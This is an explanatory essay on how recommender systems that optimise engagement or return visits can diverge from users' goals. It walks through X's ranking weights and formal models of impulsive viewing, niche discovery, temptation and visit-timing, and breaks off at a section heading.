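# When recommenders optimise for return visits instead of the user's goal

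## What the service counts and what the user came for

A recommender is a system that selects or ranks items for a particular user. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the products on a shop's front page, the order of search results and the candidates on job and dating sites. Chat assistants do something similar when they give one of many possible answers. Engineers build or tune each of these systems to increase some quantity, called its objective, which has to be something the company can count, such as clicks, sales, minutes spent or return visits. It is usually harder to count how often users get what they came for. The two often rise together, but it is hard to tell when they don't, and in particular whether a user's return shows that the last visit helped them.

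### How a recommender ranks

Meta says it ranks posts in Facebook's Feed because most of the Feed's more than two billion users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. Running the best model over every item for every visitor would take any company too much computation, so engineers split the work into stages. *Candidate generation* selects a small set from what may be billions of items, *ranking* scores that set with a slower and more accurate model, and *re-ranking* adjusts the order for business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among these aims.

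The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its code, which makes it a convenient example. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) describes a system that first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, then searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's past behaviour. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A model then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. The version of May 2026 had fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

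score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

The weights reflect how much the company values each action. X added the values it was using to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). According to JOPR's reading of that code in the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply, a 0.5% chance of a copied link and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.23. A second post has a 20% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of a copied link and no chance of a report, so its score is 0.145. The first post ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like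 it. If the first post's chance of a report were 0.1%, its score would fall to 0.016 and it would rank below the second.

The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to a tally of what other people have done, so, as JOPR points out, a single report does not cancel 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference to the sum. The service then adjusts the scores. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75%. About 35 of a few thousand candidates reach the screen.

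None of these numbers is stable. According to Mick, a commentator who follows the releases, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). In October Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported the change but cautioned that its effect on feeds was uncertain.

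In the last step, the company logs what the user does, including scrolling past, as data for the next round of training. According to *DRanker* (2026), Disney+ samples its viewers' interactions daily, keeps several months of them and retrains its homepage model frequently during the week. The model predicts whether a viewer will engage with a title and for how long. Any such log holds responses only to items the recommender showed, so the company learns little about what the user would have thought of everything else.

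### Objectives, proxies and the appeal of retention

X's formula has no term for whether the user was glad to have read the post, because nobody can observe that directly. It relies on *proxies*, which are measurable quantities used in place of one that can't be observed. Most of them are forms of *engagement*, meaning recorded use within a visit, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. *Retention* is the share of users who come back within a set period, or how often they come back. *Churn* is when a user stops coming back, for any reason.

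A user's *stated goal* is what they say, or would say if asked, that they use the service for. *Utility* is the benefit they get from it by their own considered judgement, net of what else they could have done, so an hour of passable videos has negative utility for someone who would, on reflection, rather have slept. The usual link between what the service counts and what the user wants is *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Treating a click as a request for more of the same relies on this assumption.

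"Optimising for" retention can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguishes four levels of objective. The highest level is company-wide goals such as daily active users or revenue. The second is team goals, which engineers check over six to twelve months by comparing ordinary users with a group that never received the team's changes. The third is the measures that decide whether a feature launches, typically after a test of one or two weeks, and the fourth is the predictions inside the scoring formula. Retention mostly belongs to the upper levels. Engineers pursue it indirectly, by choosing weights on clicks, replies and viewing time that they hope will bring people back, and the paper reports no consensus on how to find the best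 weights.

Companies still have good reasons to want retention. It is easy to count, since a visit either happened or it didn't. It is also closely tied to revenue, because subscribers who leave stop paying and advertisers can't reach people who never open the app. Cunningham (2023), a data scientist who had worked on such platforms, argues in the note *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by predicted engagement because doing so raises retention.

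Retention is also harder to inflate than clicks. Readers click on a misleading headline before they see the article, and their disappointment shows up later, if at all, in fewer visits. Cunningham and colleagues report two cases. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. By its own account, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run. Facebook removed several quality rules, including its penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with adverts, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. After a month those users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Most launch tests end long before two years, so they could miss such a reversal.

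### Three ways the count and the goal come apart

A company can misread its users even when it means well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases. Feeds constantly pose the same problem. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) observes that people reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch because they are tempted. A survey of 715 X users gives some idea of the result. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values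 than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Better measurement could in principle correct a misreading, because the company has no stake in the mistake.

A company can also have a conflict of interest with a user even when it understands what the user wants. Economists separate joint surplus, which makes both sides better off, from surplus that a firm extracts from its customers. A shop may know that two kettles would suit a buyer equally well, but it earns more from the more expensive one. Advertising systems build this conflict into the scores they give adverts. In *OneRanker* (2026), a paper on an industrial advertising recommender, the target value for each advert combines the user's likely response with the advertiser's bid or the value of a sale. An advert with a 2% chance of a click and a £1 bid has an expected value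 of 2p, while one with a 1% chance and a £3 bid has an expected value of 3p. The second advert ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to click on it.

Some goals end once they are met. Someone who finds a job stops looking at vacancies, and someone who meets a partner usually has no further use for a dating site. If two people stop opening a dating app, one because she has met somebody and the other because he has given up, both count as churn, and nobody could tell them apart from the visit log alone. This happens whenever a service applies a retention target to a task that ends in success, even if nobody misreads the data or acts out of greed. The company doesn't necessarily lose when users succeed, since satisfied users may recommend it after leaving or come back years later, but a thirty-day measure will miss both. Researchers have tested matching on job and dating sites directly,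 with outcomes that visit counts would not show. Search engines fall in between. Each question has an end, but people keep having questions, so a good engine may get shorter visits and more of them.

The data a company logs depends on the service it runs. According to *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), short-video apps rank by expected watch time and completion, along with likes, comments and shares, with retention as an aim. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that also runs a shop, feeds its shopping recommender each customer's recent clicks and purchases (*OneMall*, 2026). Developers of chat assistants rely on conversation ratings and on choices between pairs of answers, which Denton, Davani and colleagues criticise in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) for measuring satisfaction in the moment.

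| Service | User's likely goal | What the company logs | Success for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | To relax, or to learn something | Watch time, completion, likes, shares | Time they are glad to have spent |
| Shop | A suitable product at a fair price | Clicks, purchases, order value | A purchase they would make again |
| Search engine | An answer or a particular page | Queries, clicks, time before the next query | A correct answer, quickly |
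| Job site | A job that suits them | Searches, applications, days active | A good job, and no need to search |
| Dating site | A partner, or company for a while | Likes, matches, messages, subscriptions | The relationship they wanted |
| Chat assistant | A finished task, an explanation, someone to talk to | Ratings, messages, return visits | A sound result, with their own abilities intact |

### Why asking the user is not enough

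Asking people what they want and ranking by the answer, as the last column suggests, has its own problems. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different responses, and that on a five-point scale it is hard to get anything but a four or a five. People may also give the goal that sounds respectable. A man who says he uses a feed to follow the news, but spends most evenings there watching furniture restoration videos, may be content with his evenings. Denton and colleagues describe preferences as changing, conflicted and dependent on context, which is as much a problem for what people say as for what they do. One of the researchers behind the X survey also concedes that a feed ranked by stated values may do little more than echo the user's tastes.

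A stated goal, like a click, is evidence about utility but is not conclusive. Milli and colleagues built this idea into a statistical model and applied it to Twitter. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and estimated P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that a user values a post given everything the user did with it. Such a model needs an anchor, an action whose meaning the designer assumes. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody values a post they press it on. In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. This ordering is sensible, but it depends on the anchor, and on most platforms only a few per cent of users ever use such controls.

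### Two readings of a return visit

Return visits might seem to escape these troubles. On one view, people come back to what serves them. A click comes before the user has seen the thing clicked. A return comes afterwards, from somebody who knows what the last visit was like and can often go elsewhere at no cost, and over months such decisions draw on knowledge of the user's own life that no questionnaire would reach. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, for all their worry about crisps, leave the decision to open the service to the user's deliberate side; in their model impulse governs only how long the visit lasts. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare", although its own model measures choices and leaves welfare untested. OpenAI has given a similar reason for watching how often people return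 to ChatGPT. There is experimental support too. Several platforms have kept some users on feeds in roughly chronological order, and those users came back substantially less than users with ranked feeds, a gap that lasted for months or years. If ranking did nothing but exploit impulse, one might expect people to tire of it in that time. (The ranked feeds also included quality rules, so engagement can't take all the credit.)

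The other view accepts that people often return because a service helped them, but denies that returning shows that it did. People also open an app out of habit or because a notification lit up the phone. They go back to a network they dislike because their friends are there, or to a job site because the employers are. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", but someone who tapped a notification while half asleep is included in the daily count just like someone who came on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. They also note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. With chat assistants, the harm itself may even lead people to return. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long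 study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who has lost some skill has one more reason to consult the AI.

Both views predict that a useful service will have high retention, so comparing popular services with unpopular ones can't show which view is right. Their predictions differ when a company changes its service. If people come back to what serves them, a change that brings them back more often should also leave them better off by their own considered judgement. If they come back largely because of habit, prompting and lack of alternatives, a company can increase visits while leaving them no better off by that judgement, or worse off.

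## Models of how engagement and benefit come apart

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a change to a service can lengthen visits yet leave users worse off. They assume that the company wants only to benefit its users and gains nothing from their mistakes, so any harm in the model comes from the company misreading its users' behaviour.

### Two selves and one session

The user in the model has a deliberate self, which knows what it wants from the visit, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

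- *Value*, v, is the average benefit the deliberate self gets from an item while it still wants more.
- The *outside option*, W, is what the user could have got from the same time elsewhere.
- *Span*, q, is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- *Moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without stopping to think.

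Each session has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part has at least one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so its average length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each of these items brings a net benefit of v − W. Whether an item hooks the impulsive self makes no difference in this part, because the user would have continued anyway.

Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. There is a probability p of at least one unwanted item, p² of at least two, and so on, so the overrun has an average length of p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). These items bring the deliberate self nothing, and each costs the user W in time they could have spent elsewhere. Adding the two parts gives the average benefit of a session, E[S], and its average length in items, E[T]:

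E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the service at all, and it stays away if E[S] is negative.

For example, a video service might have W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. The wanted part lasts five videos on average, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total gain of 2.5. The company could then make its videos more moreish and change nothing else.

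| Moreishness p | Average overrun | Session length E[T] | Benefit E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Above 5/7 | – | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Sessions get steadily longer until the user abruptly quits the service. The company's session data gives no warning, because sessions are longest just before the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, if only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the benefit to the user has fallen to zero. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

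### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose the company sees average sessions lengthen from five videos to six. It may have found videos that hold the user's real interest for longer, which would raise q from 0.8 to 5/6 and the benefit from 2.5 to 3. Or it may have raised p from 0 to 0.5, which would lower the benefit to 1.5. An A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares them, would correctly show that the change lengthened sessions, but the company couldn't tell from the result why they lengthened, because the average length would be the same in both cases.

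More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. At p = 5/7, a third of the videos the user watches belong to the overrun, and the log records all of these as videos the user chose to watch. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

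A longer session can benefit the user less even when nobody acts on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of videos when a short one would have been enough. In the model, such a series has a longer span but a lower value per item. With p = 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the average session to ten videos and cuts the benefit from 2.5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than other content the company could have shown, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

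Length and benefit rise together when a company improves value and span without adding moreishness. They can also rise together when moreishness increases, because people often enjoy the things that hook them. Suppose that in the video example each increase in p brings an equal increase in v. The benefit then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where sessions last just over six videos. Beyond that point it falls, reaching zero at p = 0.87, where sessions last nearly twelve. A company would therefore serve its users worse by removing everything moreish than by keeping some of it, and worse still by adding moreishness for as long as sessions lengthened. Maximising length is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. That may be true of a library of lectures, but it seems unlikely for a feed that mixes friends'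 news with celebrity gossip.

A company could test whether its content is moreish by adding other evidence to its session data, such as how people respond to interruptions. A suggested break has little effect on someone who still wants to watch, but it gives someone who has watched longer than they wanted to a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay removes a chance to leave, so if it lengthens sessions of gossip far more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

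Surveys are another method, but they need careful reading. With v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the formulas imply that a session of ten videos brings an average benefit of about 2.6, against 0.8 for a session of five, because in most long sessions the user wanted a lot. A company that surveyed its users would therefore find the longest sessions the most satisfying. This would not justify lengthening sessions by any means available, since raising p to 0.6 would lengthen them but reduce the average benefit from 1.5 to 1. It would be more useful to compare versions of the service and see whether the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction.

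### What a return visit rules out

In this model a return is more informative than a long session, because the deliberate self decides whether to return. A user who comes back expects a positive benefit, even after allowing for the overrun. A return therefore rules out net harm, but it is weak evidence of how much good the service does. The user in the example returns both at p = 0, where the benefit is 2.5, and at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.17. A company that lengthened sessions as far as it could without losing this user would provide almost no benefit.

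The number of returns becomes more useful if people's alternatives vary. Suppose W changes from one evening to the next, with every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely. With v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the user opens the service whenever W is below 7.5 divided by the average session length. This happens every evening at p = 0, three evenings in four at p = 0.5, and half of evenings at p = 5/7. Sessions lengthen from 5 videos to 6 and then to 7.5, but the average number watched per evening, counting evenings away, falls from 5 to 4.5 and then to 3.75. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this combination of longer and fewer sessions, which a company would miss if it looked only at people who opened the service. Other researchers have tried to infer benefit from the timing of returns.

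Some visits begin without a deliberate decision, though. When a friend sends a video through another app, the recipient is watching before they have decided to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat such embedded content as a visit that the deliberate self had no chance to refuse. A tap on a notification could be treated in much the same way. If a count of returns includes these visits, it loses much of its advantage over session length.

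### When a yes-or-no count hides how much people care

Engagement and benefit can diverge even among users with perfect self-control. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows a user two items at a time. The user picks the one they like better at that moment, or neither. *Popular* items have about the same moderate value for everyone. *Niche* items are very valuable to a few people and have slightly negative value for the rest. For example, if one user in a hundred is a fan of a niche item, it is worth 99 to that user and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero.

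The company counts how often users pick something. If popular items have a value of 1, a user who sees two of them picks one about 84% of the time. Showing a fan a niche item worth 99 to them raises this to nearly 100%, an increase of only 16 percentage points. For everybody else, replacing one of the popular items with a niche one lowers the chance from 84% to about 76%. When fans are rare enough, the company therefore gets the most picks by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

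Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that begins by showing one item of each type. It keeps doing so for users whose choices suggest that they are fans, and gives the others two popular items from then on. The loss in engagement depends on how patient the company is, which they measure with a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means that a pick in the next round counts for 90% as much as one now. A company that cares only about the current round loses 10.6% of its engagement by trying niche items, while users gain 29.3% in benefit. At a factor of 0.9 the loss is 1.2% and the gain 51.1%, and at 0.99 they are 0.12% and 53.4%. Most non-fans reveal themselves within a round or two, so the company loses engagement mainly at the start, while fans benefit for as long as they stay. A patient company can give users nearly the greatest possible benefit with almost no loss of engagement, even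 though it never measures benefit.

These percentages are averages, and almost all of the gain goes to the fans. The typical user gets a slightly worse list at the start and nothing in return. The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that each fan values niche items more when fans are rarer. Besbes and colleagues relax this assumption in simulations with a wider spread of tastes, and with a company that knows nothing about tastes in advance, and find the same pattern when few enough people like niche items. They leave out users who tire of a type of item, whose tastes change, or who act against their own interests, and allow for only one kind of niche.

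The result matters for retention because a return visit is also recorded as yes or no. If a subscriber already opens a music service every morning for tolerable background music, the service can't gain another morning visit by introducing them to a composer they would love for the rest of their life.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Recommending whatever is most worthwhile can fail if people choose partly on impulse. One of the researchers behind Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), *Recommendation and Temptation*, chose the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

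In their model, every item has two scores for each user. *Enrichment* is what the user really wants from the item, whether long-term benefit or something else they care about, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and their options always include something outside the service. The following example uses invented scores for a user whose choices weight enrichment at one quarter and temptation at three quarters.

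| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Going to bed | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user goes to bed and gets an enrichment of 6. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gets 7. If it then adds the cat videos to the list, the user picks those and gets 2. In the usual theory of choice an extra option can't hurt, because people can ignore it, but here it costs the user most of the benefit. (Kleinberg and colleagues find something similar when they let users choose from a menu. More options bring better choices but also more chances to get hooked, and the menu that maximises viewing is usually, though not always, longer than the one that is best for the user.)

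Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting both the chance that the user picks it and what they will do if they don't. The service should therefore show something tempting enough to compete if the user would otherwise gamble online, but something dull or nothing at all if they would otherwise revise for an exam the next day. A company with a retention target would find this policy hard to follow because it sometimes requires sending the user away.

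The proof assumes that the company knows every score, but the company can see only choices and ratings. Anwar and colleagues estimate the scores by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The difference between what someone watches and how they rate it then shows how much temptation affects their choices. The method also requires an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are, which the company would have to get by asking them.

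In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their recommender produced more enrichment than ones that ranked by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so these results show only that the method works if real people behave that way too. A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data didn't record what people had been offered and turned down, so the researchers had to reconstruct the choices. They say the model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where recommending a post practically makes someone read it.

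### What it costs a user to steer

Users can try to teach a recommender themselves by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when this is worth the effort. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's deliberate self decides whether to engage with something and the impulsive self determines for how long. The recommender's objective is to maximise engagement, and it adapts to each user's behaviour.

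His example is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a certain singer, whose songs are engaging and distracting. If she plays the singer's songs whenever the service suggests them, she looks just like the many listeners who want to hear that singer all day. To show that she is different, she has to refuse the suggestions and give up whatever she would have gained from listening.

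Suppose the singer's music is worth 8 to her while she works and calm music is worth 10. She can accept 8 every time, or take nothing once and get 10 from then on. Refusing pays only if she looks far enough ahead. In general, where r(a) is the reward from the tempting item and r(b) the reward from the better one, the number of interactions over which she plans must be greater than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

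which in this case is 5. If the singer's music were worth 9, she would have to plan over more than 10. The burden is thus heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, although she also has less to gain in that case. A user who plans less far ahead goes on accepting the tempting item, and the recommender has no reason to offer anything else. The formula applies when the other users' tastes dominate what the system shows by default. If enough people want calm music at work, she can steer the service without looking so far ahead.

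A button for showing disinterest can make this easier, even though pressing it is a nuisance, because she no longer has to refuse the singer altogether. If the singer's music keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender knows how each type of user behaves. Both assumptions probably understate the burden. A button also helps only if people use it, and few do.

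### Users who misjudge themselves

A return visit rules out net harm only if users can foresee how they will behave once they have opened the app. They don't need to know p or q, but they must know roughly how much good a visit will do them overall. Suppose that the videos in the first example have a moreishness of 0.8 and the user believes that it is 0.5. The user expects a benefit of 1.5, stays for nine videos on average, and ends up 1.5 worse off than if they had done something else. They will keep returning as long as they hold the mistaken belief. Experience should correct it eventually, but people can go on for years underestimating how much they will watch in an evening. Economists have measured self-control problems of this kind in field experiments.

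Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who learn from experience instead of having foresight. These users combine planning with habits that grow stronger whenever an action brings a quick reward. A short visit to the service may turn into a long one, with unpleasant after-effects. When the recommender tried to maximise engagement and most content was highly addictive, users mostly settled into what the researchers class as addicted behaviour, repeatedly choosing the quick reward over the better long-term policy. When most content was not addictive, users gradually left for healthier activities. Retention was therefore highest where the service did the most harm, the reverse of what would happen if users had foresight. The researchers then added a second module to the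 recommender that discouraged long sessions. This reduced addicted behaviour, though in the simplest version many users eventually left altogether. The simulation used a small artificial environment with no real users, so it shows what can happen when habits form but not how often it does.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that items are independent and that the company doesn't adjust its selection during a session. In real feeds, one cliffhanger leads to the next, and the system may learn within minutes what is working. When they replace the random moment when the user has had enough with a steady decline in interest, the user's behaviour stays much the same. But nothing in the model carries over from one day to the next, so it can't represent a habit or a service that makes the alternatives worse. If a user's friends stop meeting in person because they all use the same app, W falls.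 In the video example, a fall in W from 1 to 0.8 would keep the user coming back until p reached 0.81 instead of 0.71. A return shows that the service is better than the remaining alternatives, which the service may have made worse.

### Whether the deliberate self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. They present this as a perspective they adopted, and the mathematics can't justify it.

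The main case against it comes from economics. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would think or why it should have authority over the rest of the person. In one experiment they discuss, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, whatever the time of delivery. The time of day seems a poor reason for choosing differently, so the choices are inconsistent, but we can't tell from this whether the apple or the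 Mars bar is the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They see no comparable standard for snacks, and it is hard to see one for videos.

Anwar and colleagues suggest offering each new user a choice between their recommender and one that maximises engagement. They expect users to pick theirs, because the deliberate self would be choosing. They are probably right, but the proposal assumes that the deliberate self should decide. Someone setting up an account on a Sunday morning is like the worker choosing a snack after lunch, and might choose differently at eleven at night.

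One reply to Infante and colleagues, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that economists can defend reconstructed preferences without an inner rational agent if they rely on *structural* rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, instead of assumptions about how people reason. On this approach, a user who keeps spending evenings on an app and regrets most of them has a conflict that they themselves have reason to resolve. But coherence alone doesn't determine how they should resolve it, since they could either spend fewer evenings on the app or stop regretting them.

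In four experiments with 3,399 American adults, *The Head, Heart, and Soul* found that whether people attribute someone's authentic preference to careful reasoning or gut impulse depends on the context. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that most research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later work has undermined.

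In the video example, the model gives items in the overrun a value of zero, but a person may enjoy them somewhat and see nothing wrong with that. If each one were worth 0.5 to the user, the benefit would reach zero at p = 5/6, not 5/7, and someone who quit at 5/7 would be giving up something good. If each were worth 1, as much as the alternative, the overrun would do the user no harm and longer sessions would no longer indicate a problem. Plenty of people would, on reflection, defend an idle hour in front of the television. The model's warning applies to time that people would not defend, and the model can't determine how much of their time that is.

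## Models of when a return visit signals benefit

In the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user either keeps coming back or quits for good. Real users usually change their habits more gradually. Someone getting less out of a service may go from opening it twice a day to twice a week. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) try to measure benefit from changes like this. They start from the intuition that a visit that benefits a user keeps drawing them back for a long time, while the pull of a merely tempting visit soon wears off. If that is right, a company could estimate benefit from when people return, without asking them.

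The title of Agarwal and colleagues' paper refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues or Shirali, Agarwal and colleagues allow for people who open the app on impulse. This is more realistic, but it means that a return visit no longer rules out net harm.

### Visits that trigger visits

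Their model is a *Hawkes process*, which describes events that make further events more likely for a while. Earthquakes are a standard example, since each one raises the chance of aftershocks and the chance then falls back towards its usual level. *Time-Sensitive Recommendation from Recurrent User Activities* had already used processes of this kind to predict when people would next return to a web service. Agarwal and colleagues split the effect of each visit into two parts that fade at different speeds. The user's rate of visiting at time t is

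λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum Σ runs over all the user's earlier visits, and t′ is the time of each one. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- λ(t), the *intensity*, is the number of visits to expect per unit of time at moment t, given the visits so far.
- μ is the base rate, at which the user would visit even if earlier visits had no effect.
- α₁ is the impulsive effect of a visit, meaning the average number of further visits that it directly triggers through impulse.
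- α₂ is the beneficial effect, meaning the average number that it directly triggers because it did the user good.
- β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of the two effects. The model assumes that β₁ is larger, so impulse fades faster.

The term e^(−β(t − t′)) equals 1 at the moment of the visit and shrinks towards zero afterwards. Multiplying it by β keeps the total number of triggered visits at α, however fast the effect fades. A higher decay rate β makes the effect start stronger and fade sooner.

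In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues mostly use a decay rate of 4 for the impulsive effect and 1 for the beneficial effect. After one unit of time, the impulsive effect has fallen to e⁻⁴, or about 2% of its starting size, and the beneficial effect to e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the unit is a day, the impulsive effect halves about every four hours and the beneficial effect about every seventeen.

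### The same number of visits at different times

Imagine a gossip feed and a recipe site, each with a base rate of 0.3 visits a day. A visit to the gossip feed has an impulsive effect of 0.4 and a beneficial effect of 0.1. For the recipe site the numbers are the other way round. On either service, a visit directly triggers 0.5 more on average, each of those triggers another 0.5, and so on. Every visit that the user would have made anyway therefore leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits in total, and the long-run rate is the same for both services:

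μ / (1 − (α₁ + α₂)) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits a day

A company that counted returns would conclude that the two services were equally good. The timing of the returns is quite different, though.

| | Gossip feed | Recipe site |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive effect, α₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Beneficial effect, α₂ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Visits per day in the long run | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of directly triggered visits within six hours | 55% | 30% |
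| Share of directly triggered visits after more than a day | 9% | 30% |

A visit log doesn't show which visits triggered which others, so the method estimates μ, α and β as the values that make the whole sequence of recorded visits most probable.

The two effects also depend on what the user saw. The model represents each item as a list of numbers and averages the lists for all the items in a visit. It gives each user two lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what benefits them. Comparing the visit's average with each of the user's lists gives a score between −1 and 1, which the formula (score + 1)/4 converts to an effect between 0 and 0.5. A visit that scores 0.6 for moreishness and −0.6 for benefit has effects of 0.4 and 0.1, like a visit to the gossip feed.

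Suppose a service offers both recipes and gossip. If recipes tend to make a user visit more often for days, while gossip tends to produce a burst of visits that ends by the evening, the model's estimate will be that recipes, rather than gossip, benefit this user. The company can then rank items solely by their estimated benefit to that user. Likes and watch time may help to describe the items, but the model uses only visit times to estimate their benefit.

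### What the theorem requires

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their model is *identifiable*, which means that two different sets of parameter values can't produce the same statistical pattern of visits. They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grows. Their main conditions are these:

- Both decay rates are above zero, and they are different.
- The company knows the formula that links content to the two effects, and already has a numerical description of every item.
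- Content varies enough to reveal how the user responds to every feature in those descriptions. There is also at least one stretch of time in which the user would see the same items whenever they arrived, as when a feed has not yet refreshed.
- What the user sees does not depend on when they visited before.

The proof begins with the period when the content doesn't change. During that period, the effect of a visit is the sum of two exponential curves. By a statistical result from 1961, only one pair of such curves can produce a given sum, so the sum determines the decay rates. The variation in content at other times then shows which features contribute to each curve.

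The theorem guarantees that a company can separate a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, but treating the slow-fading effect as benefit is an assumption about people that visit times alone can't confirm.

### One simulated user

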